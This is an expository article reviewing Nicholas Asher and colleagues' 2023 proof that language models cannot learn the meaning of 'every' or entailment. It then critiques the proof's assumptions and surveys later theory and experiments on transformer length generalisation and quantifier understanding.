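# Nicholas Asher's claimed learnability limits for language models: reception and critique

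## What does the paper claim, and how does its proof work?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on very large collections of writing. The program predicts missing or upcoming words, and the training procedure then corrects its internal settings. These programs write fluently, but researchers disagree about how much of the meaning of language they learn. In *Limits for learning with Language Models*, Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023) try to explain, with a mathematical proof, some failures that other researchers had found in tests. They argue that a language model cannot learn the full meaning of "every" from predicting strings of words, and that without it the model cannot learn what it means for one sentence to follow from others.

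Nicholas Asher is a formal semanticist (someone who studies linguistic meaning using logic) and an emeritus research director of the French research agency CNRS at IRIT, a computer science institute in Toulouse. He was a professor of philosophy and linguistics at the University of Texas at Austin from 1982 to 2006, according to *Nicholas Asher* (2023), a CV from ANITI, the Toulouse AI institute that helped to fund the paper. Asher and his co-authors, Swarnadeep Bhar, Akshay Chaturvedi, Julie Hunter and Soumya Paul, presented the work in Toronto in July 2023 at \*SEM, a conference on computational semantics.

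The claim covers more than one word. According to the authors, "always", "never", "necessarily", "if" and "because" all depend on universal quantification (written ∀ in logic), which means saying that something holds for every member of a domain. The authors have practical uses in mind, such as telling a robot to tighten every screw of a door or never to walk on an aeroplane wing, where getting the instruction mostly right is not good enough.

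### Truth in every situation

Formal semanticists describe the meaning of a sentence by its truth conditions, the circumstances in which it would be true. They represent each circumstance with a logical model, which is a collection of objects and their properties. We call these models "situations" here to avoid confusion with language models. For example, "Every door is locked" is true in a situation if each door in it is locked, and false otherwise.

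Truth conditions also define entailment. Some sentences entail another if it is true in every situation where they are all true. "Socrates is a man" entails "someone is a man", because any situation in which Socrates is a man contains a man. Asher and colleagues hold that a sentence's entailments completely capture its truth-conditional meaning, since two sentences have the same entailments exactly when they are true in the same situations. They therefore consider reasoning part of knowing a language, and hold that a speaker who cannot use a word in correct inferences does not really know what it means.

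The definition of entailment uses the words "every situation", and there are infinitely many situations. The authors therefore conclude that anyone who truly grasps entailment must grasp "every" over infinite domains, at least those whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Small domains are not an adequate substitute, because "every" is not needed there. With three objects, "every object is blue" is equivalent to "a1 is blue and a2 is blue and a3 is blue". A learner that treats the two as the same has a list of three facts, which is compatible with a fourth object that is red. As the authors put it, a learner that equates ∀ with a conjunction of fixed length will find "everything is blue" consistent with "not everything is blue" as soon as the domain is larger.

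### Situations as strings

A language model processes strings, so the authors represent situations as strings. They borrow from continuation semantics, which defines the meaning of a string by the longer strings that contain it. Their toy language has names for infinitely many objects (a1, a2, a3 and so on) and a single property, being blue. Each "word" is a whole statement about one object, such as "a1 is blue" or "a1 is not blue", and a string of these words describes a situation.

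A string of three letters can describe three objects in a fixed order, with B for blue and N for not blue. There are 2³ = 8 possible strings: BBB, BBN, BNB, BNN, NBB, NBN, NNB and NNN. "Every object is blue" is true only in BBB. "a1 is blue", where a1 is the first object, is true in the four strings that start with B. The first sentence entails the second because the strings that fit the first are a subset of the strings that fit the second.

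The same holds at any length. Of the 1,024 strings of length ten, one is all blue, and so is exactly one infinite string.

Learning "every" means finding the correct hypothesis, where a hypothesis is a candidate rule that sorts strings into those that fit a concept and those that do not. The correct one, which the authors call h∀, accepts only all-blue strings. One rival is "the first three objects are blue". On strings of length three, both rules accept only BBB. At length four they differ, because the rival accepts BBBN as well as BBBB. A learner that has seen no string longer than three words therefore has no data that distinguishes the two rules. The authors ask whether training on finite strings can ever lead a language model to h∀ for the infinite case.

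### The proof for "every"

To answer, they need a standard for having learned something. Definition 3 in the paper supplies it under the name effective learning. A model effectively learns a hypothesis h if, after a finite amount of training, there is a fixed threshold α such that

μ(s | h) > α > μ₀(s | h) exactly when the string s fits h.

Here μ(s | h) is the probability that the trained model assigns to the string s given the hypothesis h, and μ₀(s | h) is that probability before training. The formula requires that all strings that fit the concept, and only those, move from below the threshold to above it during training. The authors describe the model's task as computing either the probability that a string fits h∀ or the probability of the string given h∀. The formula uses the second.

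According to Proposition 2, a model that can effectively learn h∀ for arbitrarily long finite strings can also effectively learn it for infinite strings. The authors argue by contradiction. If the model failed on the infinite case, it would accept some infinite string that is not all blue. That string must contain a non-blue object at some position, say the 500th. But the model has learned h∀ for length 500, so it has already ruled out those first 500 words and any string that begins with them.

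The authors use this in reverse, arguing that if the infinite case can't be learned, then some finite length can't be learned either. They then give two separate arguments that the infinite case can't be learned.

A language model that writes one word at a time computes a string's probability by multiplying the probability of the first word by the probability of each later word given the words before it. Each factor is at most 1, so the product tends to shrink as words are added. The authors call a distribution non-degenerate if, for any given drop in probability, adding some number of words produces that drop or reduces the string's probability to zero. In Proposition 1, they state that every model that multiplies in this way has a non-degenerate distribution. Their reason is that a continuation's probability falls steadily as it gets longer.

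They also give an intuitive reason for wanting the property. The colours of new objects are independent of those of old ones, so a learner should treat all continuations as equally likely and settle on the least general hypothesis that its evidence supports.

Proposition 3 follows. Suppose the model has learned h∀ up to some length, so that the all-blue strings it has been given score above α. Adding more blue objects produces a longer string that still fits "every object is blue", but its probability keeps falling as it grows and at some length drops below α. A string that fits the concept then scores below the threshold, which violates Definition 3.

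Suppose α is 0.5 and the model assigns a probability of 99% to each successive "is blue". The probability of the whole string is about 0.505 after 68 words and just under 0.5 after 69. At 99.9% per word, it still falls below α, but only after 693 words.

**Equal weights before training.** Proposition 4, which does not use the shrinking product, assumes a maximum-entropy prior, meaning that all hypotheses are treated as equally likely before training. The authors describe this prior as usual for models of this kind. The proposition also assumes that the model learns by inductive inference, by which they mean a rationally justifiable way of revising probabilities in light of data, such as Bayes's rule.

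Suppose such a model has learned h∀ for strings of length n and now meets strings with m further objects. There are 2ᵐ ways to colour the new objects. The training data concern only the first n, so they favour none of these continuations over the others, and neither does the prior. The authors conclude that the probability the model gives to the all-blue string, on the hypothesis h∀, falls to 1/2ᵐ of what it was. Ten unseen objects leave 1,024 equally weighted continuations, of which one is all blue, and a score of 0.9 becomes roughly 0.0009. (The paper multiplies the number of hypotheses by 2ᵐ as well. That count fits hypotheses that each pick out a single string, 8 of them at length three and 8,192 at length thirteen.)

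Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, later recast the argument using a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke. In the puzzle, a person has only ever added numbers below 57. Their past sums fit addition, but they fit a rule called "quus" equally well, which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. The past sums alone don't determine which rule the person was following.

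An obvious reply is that a learner could assume "every object is blue" and drop the assumption at the first counterexample. Logicians call this learning in the limit, and here it requires at most one change of mind. Barman and colleagues answer that the method presupposes that "every" keeps one meaning as the domain grows, which is the point in dispute. They cite the 2023 result to argue that the method fails for a learner whose evidence leaves all cases outside the training range about equally probable.

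Since the infinite case is unlearnable, the contrapositive of Proposition 2 gives Corollary 1, which states that every model has some finite length at which it cannot effectively learn h∀. Proposition 6 extends this from "every" to whole sets of hypotheses. Each model has a largest length n at which its hypotheses are learnable, and beyond n they are not. The authors argue that without this limit, the model could combine its best rule for each length to arrive at an infinite concept that they have shown to be unlearnable.

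Asher and his co-authors expect the ceiling on what a model can master to differ between models and to be generally lower for smaller ones, though the paper gives no way to calculate it. They also think this ceiling separates their result from David Hume's problem of induction, that past cases never guarantee future ones. Hume's problem does not imply a finite bound on what a learner can master, and their result relies on particular features of language models.

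### Beyond "every": the Borel hierarchy

The authors then widen the claim using the Borel hierarchy, a tool from set theory that ranks sets of infinite strings by how many layers of infinite "and" and "or" it takes to define them. They treat a concept as the set of infinite strings that fit it, so the hierarchy also ranks concepts.

The lowest level, Δ⁰₁, contains concepts that a finite beginning of the string settles. For example, the first two words settle whether "a1 is blue and a2 is not blue" is true, whatever comes later. Theorem 2 states that a language model can effectively learn such concepts if it considers only hypotheses of this kind, built from beginnings no longer than its training strings. There are finitely many of these hypotheses, so training can eliminate the wrong ones until the right one is left.

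"All objects are blue" is one level up, because it is an infinite "and" (a1 is blue, and a2 is blue, and so on), labelled Π⁰₁. A finite beginning can refute it but never confirm it. Theorem 2 states that a model with a non-degenerate distribution or a maximum-entropy prior cannot effectively learn any concept of this type. The proof repeats the two arguments above with an arbitrary infinite "and" in place of "every". Such a model cannot effectively learn the negation, "some object is not blue", which is an infinite "or" (Σ⁰₁), because it could then learn the original statement by swapping the answers.

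For this general version, Asher and colleagues define learning using statistical learning theory. To learn a concept, a model needs a procedure whose error approaches that of the best available hypothesis as the number of examples grows, uniformly across all distributions the examples might come from. By a standard theorem, a set of hypotheses is learnable in this sense if and only if its VC dimension, the largest number of examples it can label in every possible way, is finite. Asher and colleagues infer that the hypotheses for infinite "and" concepts have infinite VC dimension.

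Proposition 5 extends the learnability limit to everything above the bottom level, and the authors place some ordinary features of conversation above that level. The idea comes from *Message Exchange Games in Strategic Contexts* (Asher, Paul and Venant, 2016), which treats a conversation between opponents as an infinite string of moves because neither side knows who will have the last word. Some goals in such a conversation are simple. For example, if a job candidate wins the post by mentioning her theorem at any point, her goal can be expressed with a single infinite "or".

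Other goals have two layers. In the 1992 US presidential campaign, Bill Clinton aimed to keep bringing the debate back to the economy. In an endless debate, this means that after every point in the conversation, the economy comes up again at some later point, which is an infinite "and" of infinite "or"s. The demand that a speaker answer every attack has the same form, because for each attack there must be a reply.

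Consistency and coherence are conditions on a whole conversation too. A speaker is inconsistent if they claim to have proved a theorem and also that nobody has found a proof, and incoherent if they answer "A man fell off a bridge" with "No, John is a basketball player". The 2023 paper puts discourse consistency and coherence at the two-layer level, Π⁰₂, and having more unrefuted attacks than one's opponent one level higher, at Π⁰₃. If Proposition 5 holds, a language model cannot effectively learn any of these, and the authors say that full conversational mastery requires them.

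Even at the bottom level, a model can learn concepts only if it takes word order into account. If the toy language has a second property, such as "large", a model that ignores order cannot tell "a1 is large and not blue" from "a1 is not large and blue", since both contain the same words. The authors state in Proposition 7 that such a model cannot learn even the concepts that a finite beginning settles, and they add that it will not reason soundly with "and", "not" and "if" either.

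### Concessions and remedy

The authors claim that string prediction, under their assumptions, will not lead a model to the right function for "every". They do not dispute that a neural network can represent the word. They cite a well-known 1989 result by Kurt Hornik and colleagues, that networks can approximate a very wide class of functions as closely as one likes, and accept that it covers the functions at issue. Since they assume nothing about a model's memory, they take their own result to hold for language models of any size.

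They also think a language model probably learns the meanings of many nouns, adjectives and verbs, or very good approximations of them, because a finite sample of cases can fix those meanings. They expect models to succeed at translation and summarisation too, which may involve no logical inference, as long as the texts stay within the model's ceiling.

In their limitations section, Asher and his co-authors call their assumptions about learning "rather mild", but add that they do not know whether their claims hold under different ones. They have not examined ways of narrowing the set of hypotheses in advance, although linguists have proposed constraints on which quantifiers human languages contain. They also say little about how the meaning of "every" combines with the meanings of the words around it, and they leave open why a model sometimes seems to learn something on one task and then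 cannot use it on another.

Asher and his coauthors conclude that language models will continue to operate "without formal guarantees" on tasks that require entailment and deep understanding of language. They think this explains made-up answers and elementary reasoning mistakes, and they report small tests of BERT, RoBERTa and ChatGPT as support. In their view, more data and larger models may raise scores, but performance will stay unstable. They argue that connecting a model to outside sources of knowledge will not fix this either, because the model would still lack the logic that holds sentences together.

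They recommend building knowledge of linguistic structure into the models, so that a learner has fewer hypotheses to choose from. As a precedent, they cite work that builds the laws of physics into neural networks. Ideally, they say, a learner would start with a reduced set of candidate meanings for "every".

Asher has since worked on proposals in this spirit. One paper, listed on the ACL Anthology's page *Nicholas Asher*, treats "not" as an operation on a language model's internal representations, whereas the usual approach treats it as one more element within them. According to the abstract, this improves results on fill-in-the-blank and inference tasks with negation, without extra training on negative sentences. Barman and colleagues propose adding two general abilities. Abstraction replaces particular values with variables to form a general rule, and recursion lets a finite procedure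 keep running over an infinite domain. The researchers have not yet built these abilities into a model.

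## Do the proof's assumptions hold for real transformers?

Some objections to the proof rely only on the paper's own definitions. Others draw on published research about transformers, the type of network used in nearly all current language models, though most of that research was done for other purposes.

### Shrinking probabilities

Proposition 3 requires a string's probability to fall below any fixed threshold as the string grows. Asher and colleagues infer that it does because the probability keeps falling, but a number can keep falling without approaching zero. Suppose a model gives the first "is blue" a probability of 1/2, the second 3/4, the third 7/8 and so on. The product falls at every step but never drops below 0.288, so it stays above a threshold of 0.25 however long the string gets.

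Transformers cannot do this. They turn scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which never gives a word a probability of exactly 0 or 1. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) proves that a transformer of fixed depth always gives the end-of-text marker at least a fixed positive probability ε, however long the text already is. Any other word then gets at most 1 − ε, and a string of n words gets at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) also shows that transformers put all their probability on finite strings. In later work, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) give another reason. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* proves that the rescaling step at the end of a standard transformer confines its final internal vector to a fixed size, which also limits the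 scores computed from that vector.

So Proposition 1's conclusion is correct for transformers, but the reason given for it is insufficient. How quickly the probability of an all-blue string shrinks depends on the size of the scores. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and scores between −10 and 10, no word can have a probability above about 99.99%, so the string's probability must fall below 0.5 within about 6,700 words. With scores between −20 and 20, it could stay above 0.5 for three trillion words.

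A more serious objection is that the probability of a string is the wrong thing to measure. If a prompt lists the colors of a thousand objects and asks "Is everything blue?", the model only has to produce one word. The probability of "yes" doesn't include the probabilities of the thousand statements in the prompt, so it need not fall as the list grows. Asher and his co-authors tested models with questions of this kind, but their formal definition of learning uses the probability of the list itself.

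Simple counting shows that Definition 3 is too strict. Theorem 2 counts "a1 is blue" as learnable. At length eleven, 1,024 strings fit this concept, and their probabilities add up to at most 1, so they can't all exceed 0.001. Infinitely many infinite strings fit it, so no threshold above zero works for the infinite case, and even this concept is unlearnable under Definition 3. A perfect speaker would also fail the test, because there are so many true descriptions to choose from.

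The paper's alternative quantity, the probability that a given string fits the concept, avoids this problem, but it need not shrink as the string gets longer. By Bayes's rule it is a ratio of string probabilities, and the numerator and denominator can shrink together. If a model gives "is blue" 99% and "is not blue" 1% at every step, the all-blue string is 99 times as likely as the same string with one non-blue object, whatever the string's length.

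In a similar dispute about grammar, some linguists argued that if a model knew grammar, a probability threshold should separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, reply that a string's probability also depends on how likely anyone is to express its message. GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely discuss several moons. Across 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, they confirmed that probability separates unmatched strings poorly, while differences within closely matched pairs track human judgements. The study concerns grammar, not entailment, but the problem with a fixed threshold is the same.

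Long lists can also make a yes-or-no answer harder for another reason. Transformers combine information through attention, which uses a function called softmax to turn scores for the items in the input into weights that add up to 1. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that if the scores differ by at most δ, no item among n can get more than e^δ/n of the weight. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), δ averaged 5.7 in Google's Gemma 2B. At that value, no item in a list of 10,000 could get more than about 3% of the weight, so the model might miss a single non-blue object. The researchers suggest adjusting softmax to keep attention focused on longer inputs. *SSA* (2025) describes the opposite fault, in which widely spread scores put almost all the weight on one item when the task requires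 looking at many. Either fault could plausibly cause a length limit, but neither is related to the probability of generating the list.

### Equal weight on every hypothesis

With the equal starting weights of Proposition 4, observed objects carry no information about unobserved ones. This closely resembles a "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learner beats any other when results are averaged over all possible problems. Asher and colleagues distinguish their work from such theorems in a footnote, on the grounds that it exploits particular features of language models. Proposition 3 does use such a feature, the way these models multiply probabilities, but the proof of Proposition 4 uses only the equal weights and the independence of new objects from old ones, so it would apply to any learner with those weights.

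Even a small departure from equal weights changes the result. Suppose a learner initially assigns a 1% probability to all objects being blue, however many there are, and spreads the other 99% evenly over all possible colourings. After ten blue objects, Bayes's rule raises the 1% to about 91%. After twenty, it is above 99.99%, and this belief covers all later objects.

Real networks seem to start with unequal weights. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that nearly all uniformly sampled datasets have no pattern, while real data are highly compressible. They measured the complexity of number sequences by the length of the formula needed to produce them, and found that GPT-3 generated simple sequences with exponentially higher probability. Larger versions favoured simplicity more, and untrained, randomly initialised language models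 had the same bias. Such a bias would probably favour a pattern as simple as "all blue".

In *Learnability and semantic universals*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2019) trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence item by item, to judge quantified sentences. They compared pairs of quantifiers, with about thirty training runs per pair. The networks learned "at least 4" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2", and "at least 3" faster than either "the first 3" or "the last 3". The last two comparisons are relevant because the alternatives to "every" in the 2023 paper, such as "the first three objects are blue", also depend on order. The networks also learned "not all", which amounts to learning "all" with the answers swapped.

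Asher and colleagues cite this study in support of narrowing the hypotheses in advance. Yet the study used a standard network with no such restriction, and the network still learned some quantifiers more easily than others. The study also quotes a warning that a smaller hypothesis space may help little if a learner can quickly ignore the implausible options. Later research fits the study's view. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) cites work by Iris van de Pol and colleagues showing that quantifiers with the properties common to human languages have shorter minimal descriptions. It also cites work by Sonia Ramotowska, Leendert van Maanen and Jakub Szymanik showing that adults' learning of a new quantifier tracks the same properties.

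None of this guarantees that a given network will learn "every". Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik trained and tested their networks on lists of at most twenty objects. They also acknowledge that simplicity depends on which concepts one takes as basic, and a network's basic operations might make an unwanted rule simple. The evidence undermines the assumption of equal weights but doesn't prove that the actual weights are the right ones.

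The paper's own remark that a learner should settle on the least general hypothesis also seems to support the opposite conclusion. The least general of the named candidates is "every object is blue", because it accepts only one infinite string and each of the others accepts infinitely many.

### The VC argument

Corollary 2 states that the hypotheses for concepts like "every" have infinite VC dimension. For "every", the paper's hypotheses include "all objects are blue" and, for each n, "the first 2ⁿ objects are blue". These hypotheses are nested, because any string that satisfies a stricter one also satisfies the looser ones.

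A VC dimension of 2 would require two strings that these rules can label in all four ways, including accepting only the first and accepting only the second. If the first non-blue object comes after two blue ones in one string and after four in another, any rule that accepts the first string also accepts the second, so no rule accepts the first alone. The same goes for every other pair. The VC dimension is therefore 1, and by the paper's Theorem 1 the set is learnable.

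A set of hypotheses is learnable if at least one algorithm can learn it. Asher and colleagues argue that one kind of learner fails, then wrongly infer that the VC dimension is infinite, which would mean that every algorithm fails. If "and so on" covers every possible way of sorting strings of any length, the VC dimension is indeed infinite, but then the obstacle is the size of the set, which has nothing to do with language models. Proposition 6 has a related problem, because there are only finitely many ways to sort strings of any fixed length. At length three, for example, there are 8 strings and 256 ways to sort them. A finite set always has a finite VC dimension, so Theorem 1 does not establish a length at which learnability stops.

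Still, statistical learnability only guarantees good results on cases like those in training. A learner with a perfect score on short lists could have learned a rule such as "the first 64 objects are blue". The part of the paper's argument that survives is a question about length generalisation, which means being right on inputs longer than any seen in training.

### When transformers generalise to longer inputs

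Researchers now have a partial theory of this, which uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count symbols in a string and compare the counts. A very short program can check "Every object is blue" by counting the non-blue objects so far and accepting if the count is zero.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, study an idealised learner. For each length n, it finds transformers that are right on all inputs up to length n/2 and picks one that is close to the simplest by a particular measure. They prove that if a C-RASP program can compute the target, then beyond some training length the chosen transformer is right on all inputs up to length n. The limit on complexity leaves only finitely many distinct algorithms. Each wrong one fails at some finite length, so sufficiently long training inputs rule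 out all the wrong ones. In the blue-objects example, only finitely many rules of the form "the first 2ⁿ are blue" can therefore remain as rivals, whereas in Proposition 4 new rivals of equal weight appear at every length.

The theory also predicts experimental results well. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on 17 simple formal languages, using strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 150. The transformers generalised on the 13 languages that had a C-RASP program and failed on the other four, including parity, which asks whether a symbol occurs an even number of times. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same pattern with training lengths up to 200 and test lengths up to 500.

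An earlier experiment, in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (2020), is close to the toy example. It tested transformers on Tomita 1, a language whose strings contain only 1s, and they scored 100% on strings longer than those in training. But this is weak evidence, because the researchers used only valid strings and asked which symbols could come next, so the model never had to detect a 0. In *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy* (2023), transformers had to classify strings from the Tomita languages. They were perfectly accurate at familiar lengths but struggled with longer strings. The paper attributes this to the way transformers encode position, since positions beyond the training range are new to the model.

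In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove that, for C-RASP programs in general, no algorithm can calculate from a program's size how long the training inputs need to be to identify it for all lengths. This holds even for programs with two nested layers of counting. For transformers with fixed numerical precision, as on real hardware, a sufficient length exists but can be exponential in the size of the program. The program for "every" needs just one layer, and Yang and colleagues cite an earlier, much smaller bound for such programs. A learner restricted to one-layer programs of limited size could therefore, in principle, identify "every" for all lengths from finitely many finite lists. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) obtains polynomial bounds by measuring strings by their compressed length, which is very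 short for a long run of identical symbols.

These results don't establish that ordinary training finds the right rule. The idealised learner fits every input up to a given length perfectly and uses a complexity penalty that developers don't apply, although Huang and colleagues argue that standard starting settings have a similar effect to part of this penalty. Their proof covers only two ways of handling position and assumes a fixed alphabet, whereas the paper's toy language has infinitely many names. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension to growing vocabularies, again for an idealised learner. The theory shows that training on finite strings doesn't by itself rule out learning "every", and it puts "every" among the easier cases.

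### Finite rules for infinitely many situations

Nobody has to check every possible situation to recognise an entailment, although the argument about entailment starts from a definition that refers to all of them. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that in first-order logic, the standard logic of "every", "some", "and" and "not", a sentence follows from others exactly when it can be derived from them in a finite proof using a fixed set of rules. One rule allows the step from "every object is blue" to "object 500 is blue". Another allows a conclusion about every object from an argument about one arbitrary object. A learner that mastered these rules would have a sound method for entailments over infinite domains, without examining any infinite string.

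This objection has limits. In first-order logic, a finite proof exists whenever an entailment holds, but no procedure can always establish that an entailment fails. First-order logic also can't express "most", which is on the paper's list of affected words. And a learner must still acquire the rules from finite examples. Barman and colleagues could raise the "quus" puzzle here, since a rule that worked for short sentences might have an unintended exception for long ones. The learner's problem would then be generalisation again, rather than having to grasp infinitely many situations.

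Some philosophers would go further and reject truth conditions as the starting point for a theory of meaning. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, apply Robert Brandom's view that an expression's meaning lies in its role in inference. They think this view suits language models better than a theory based on correspondence with the world, though they admit it fits awkwardly with how networks process language. On this view, a model understands "every" to the extent that it uses the word correctly in inferences. Asher and colleagues also tie meaning to correct reasoning, so the two sides may disagree more about how a learner could become competent than about what competence requires.

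People also learn "every" from finite experience, so if finite evidence were the whole obstacle, the argument would apply to them too. The natural reply is that people start with fewer hypotheses, which is the remedy the 2023 paper recommends for machines. Some evidence supports a human bias. In an experiment by Tim Hunter and Jeffrey Lidz, which Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe, children learned an invented word for "not all" faster than one for "not only". All known human languages seem to avoid simple determiners of the second type, whose meaning depends on things outside the group named by the noun. The LSTMs showed no such difference in learning the two types.

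*Neural Networks and Quantifier Conservativity* (2018) suggests that the children's bias could be innate or come from their data. Children had already heard many determiners of the usual type, while the networks saw one of that type and one of the other. If data can produce the bias, a language model might acquire it from ordinary text without anyone building it in.

### Changes in training

The paper describes models that predict masked words or following sentences, as in BERT, although its formula for string probability fits models that generate text one word at a time. Developers now usually begin with next-word prediction and then add further stages. One stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank answers and a second model learns to turn the rankings into a numerical reward. As Arai and Tsugawa explain, training then maximises this reward minus a penalty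 for moving too far from the starting model. Developers also reward answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding.

These methods weaken two of the paper's assumptions. A reward can depend directly on whether "yes" is the correct answer, whatever the probability of the list. Reinforcement learning also begins with a model already trained on a great deal of text, so equal weights on all hypotheses are an even less realistic starting point. Proposition 3 concerns the probability of generating a string and doesn't imply that a model trained on correct judgements must judge badly, although Asher and colleagues say their results cover any task that relies on string prediction, even indirectly.

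Step-by-step reasoning changes the task. A model can go through the list one object at a time, noting whether everything so far has been blue. Each step then requires only the next object and the previous note, so the same short procedure works at any length. A model with access to a computer can also write a program that does this. But the shrinking product returns in another form, because even if each written step is very likely to be correct, the chance that the whole chain is correct falls as the chain gets longer. Checking the work can reduce that risk. The rewards still come from finitely many problems of limited length, so whether the procedure works on much longer lists has to be tested.

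## What have later tests of quantifiers and entailment found?

Asher and colleagues ran some small tests in 2023. Since then, their group has tested models on the word "every" again, and other researchers have tested newer models on quantifiers, logic problems and long lists. Those researchers had different aims, so their studies bear on the 2023 claim only indirectly.

### The 2023 tests

Asher and colleagues trained BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, two models that predict masked words, to answer questions about short passages. They then gave the models descriptions such as "My car is blue. My house is blue" and asked "Is everything blue?" BERT-large was tested only on pairs of objects, and got all five uniform pairs right and all five mixed pairs wrong. RoBERTa-large was tested on lists of two to ten objects. It got all nine uniform lists right but only 4 of the 53 mixed ones, and failed on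 all 45 mixed lists of more than four objects.

A model that almost always answered "yes" would get similar scores, so the tests can't separate a poor grasp of "every" from a bias towards "yes". Under Proposition 3 of the proof, long all-blue lists should also drop below the threshold, which would make a model wrongly reject them. RoBERTa instead accepted every uniform list and wrongly accepted mixed ones. A rule like "the first three objects are blue" doesn't explain these errors either, because RoBERTa missed the odd object wherever the researchers placed it in the longer lists.

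The paper also gives examples from GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT in January 2023. One prompt described a shirt with blue bears, snails, guitars, rabbits and stars, plus fifteen hearts of unstated colour. ChatGPT answered that everything on the shirt was blue. It also accepted the invalid argument "If p then q. q, therefore p". GPT-3.5 correctly denied that a blue beret, a pink bonnet and a blue baseball cap were all blue, but said that only one was. It then correctly gave the beret's colour when asked. Asher and colleagues call these examples anecdotal because the answers varied from day to day, though they repeated each type of example many times.

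### A retest with numbers

In *SSA*, Asher's group returned to "every", citing the 2023 paper for the idea of presenting situations as sequences. The models now had to judge the statements "Every number in the sequence is positive" and "Some number in the sequence is positive". The group trained small transformers from scratch, the main one with 22.5 million parameters (adjustable internal values). The training sequences had 11 to 40 numbers, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, while the test sequences had 10 to 200 numbers and standard deviations of up to 30.

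The models stayed accurate on sequences much longer than those in training, as long as the numbers were of a familiar size. They failed when a sequence contained a number far outside the usual range. In one example, the number 70 received nearly all the attention, and the model classified the whole sequence as positive even though it contained negative numbers. The model could still correctly classify single numbers, however large, as positive or negative, so the error came from how it combined information about the numbers.

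The success on long sequences may be less impressive than it looks. Half of the numbers drawn from such a curve are negative, so only about one in a trillion random sequences of 40 is all positive. Unless the researchers balanced their data, "false" was almost always the right answer. The prompts also included the correct verdict after each earlier number, so a model could work out the answer from the last verdict and the new number alone.

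The group blames softmax, whose exponentials turn modest differences in attention score into very large differences in weight. An item with a score of 10 gets about 8,100 times the weight of an item with a score of 1. The proposed replacement, scaled signed averaging (SSA), uses a power of the score with two adjustable settings. With those settings at 1 and 2, the higher-scoring item gets only about 30 times the weight. Models with SSA made fewer errors on "every" over a wider range of lengths and number sizes, and also improved on "some".

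The gains on ordinary language are less clear. The group trained versions of BabyBERTa, a small model that learns from speech addressed to children, and tested their grammar. On superlative quantifiers, the softmax version scored 71.2%, while one SSA version scored 84.0% and another 65.3%. In a separate comparison of 114-million-parameter models, SSA raised accuracy on CB, a small three-way entailment test, from 14% to 46%. But random guessing would average about 33%, so the softmax model was a very weak baseline.

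The group also tested two of Meta's Llama models. The prompts gave five worked examples and asked for a list of true-or-false verdicts, one for each stage of the sequence, with no explanation. Llama 3.1 8B failed on numbers from wider ranges and on longer sequences. Llama 3.3 70B did better on wider ranges but also failed on longer sequences. After extra training on 26,000 sequences of up to 40 numbers, the 8B model could handle large numbers but still failed on sequences longer than those in its training. An answer for 200 numbers needs 200 verdicts in the right order, so some of these errors may be counting errors.

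The Llama results fit the 2023 prediction of a length limit, but they fit the softmax explanation less well. The retrained 8B model still used softmax, yet it could handle large numbers. A likely reason is that the small transformers turned large numbers directly into large internal vectors, whereas Llama processes numbers as text.

The results from the small transformers are harder to reconcile with the 2023 argument. These models learned from finite sequences and then judged much longer ones correctly, although the task may have been easy. Changing the attention function also reduced their errors without changing the two causes of failure given in the proof, which are shrinking string probabilities and equal weights on all hypotheses. Asher and colleagues could reply that SSA only raises the limit, which they expect to differ between models. But then the proof doesn't explain why these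 particular errors occur.

### Short logic problems

Newer models do much better than BERT on small groups. *Neither True nor False* (Nakshbandi, An and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 scenarios about groups of four to ten. In a typical scenario, a card has five hearts, three of which are red and two of which are not. Without any worked examples, six models rejected "All the hearts were red" every time, and the seventh did so 96% of the time. All seven accepted "Not all the hearts were red" at least 99% of the time.

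These models don't say "yes" to everything, but the test is easy in other ways. The text states how many hearts are red, so the model needn't check them one by one. The test also uses "all" and "not all" only with mixed groups, where "all" is always false and "not all" is always true. A model could therefore get a perfect score by giving each phrase a fixed answer.

The same study found a consistent weakness with "the". Many linguists hold that "The hearts were red" and "The hearts weren't red" are both neither true nor false when only some of the hearts are red, and adults often judge such sentences this way. On average, the models answered "neither" to both sentences in only 5% of scenarios, and the best model did so in 15%. They called the negative sentence false 84% of the time. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made this worse, and it also cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on "all" from 100%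 to 74%. Nakshbandi and colleagues don't cite the 2023 paper, and their finding concerns groups of at most ten, so a limit on long or infinite domains can't explain it.

"Every" matters in a logic problem only if there is more than one individual. If Alice is the only person, a rule about everyone is just a rule about Alice, as *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) points out. Ibragimov, Jentzen and Kuckuck (2025), in *On the logical skills of large language models*, used a much larger domain, the infinitely many sets of standard set theory. In this theory, no chain of membership can form a loop, so "There are sets A, B and C such that A is in B, B is in C and C is in A" is false. A statement of this kind is true if it describes no loop, so a short finite check is enough to tell whether it is true.

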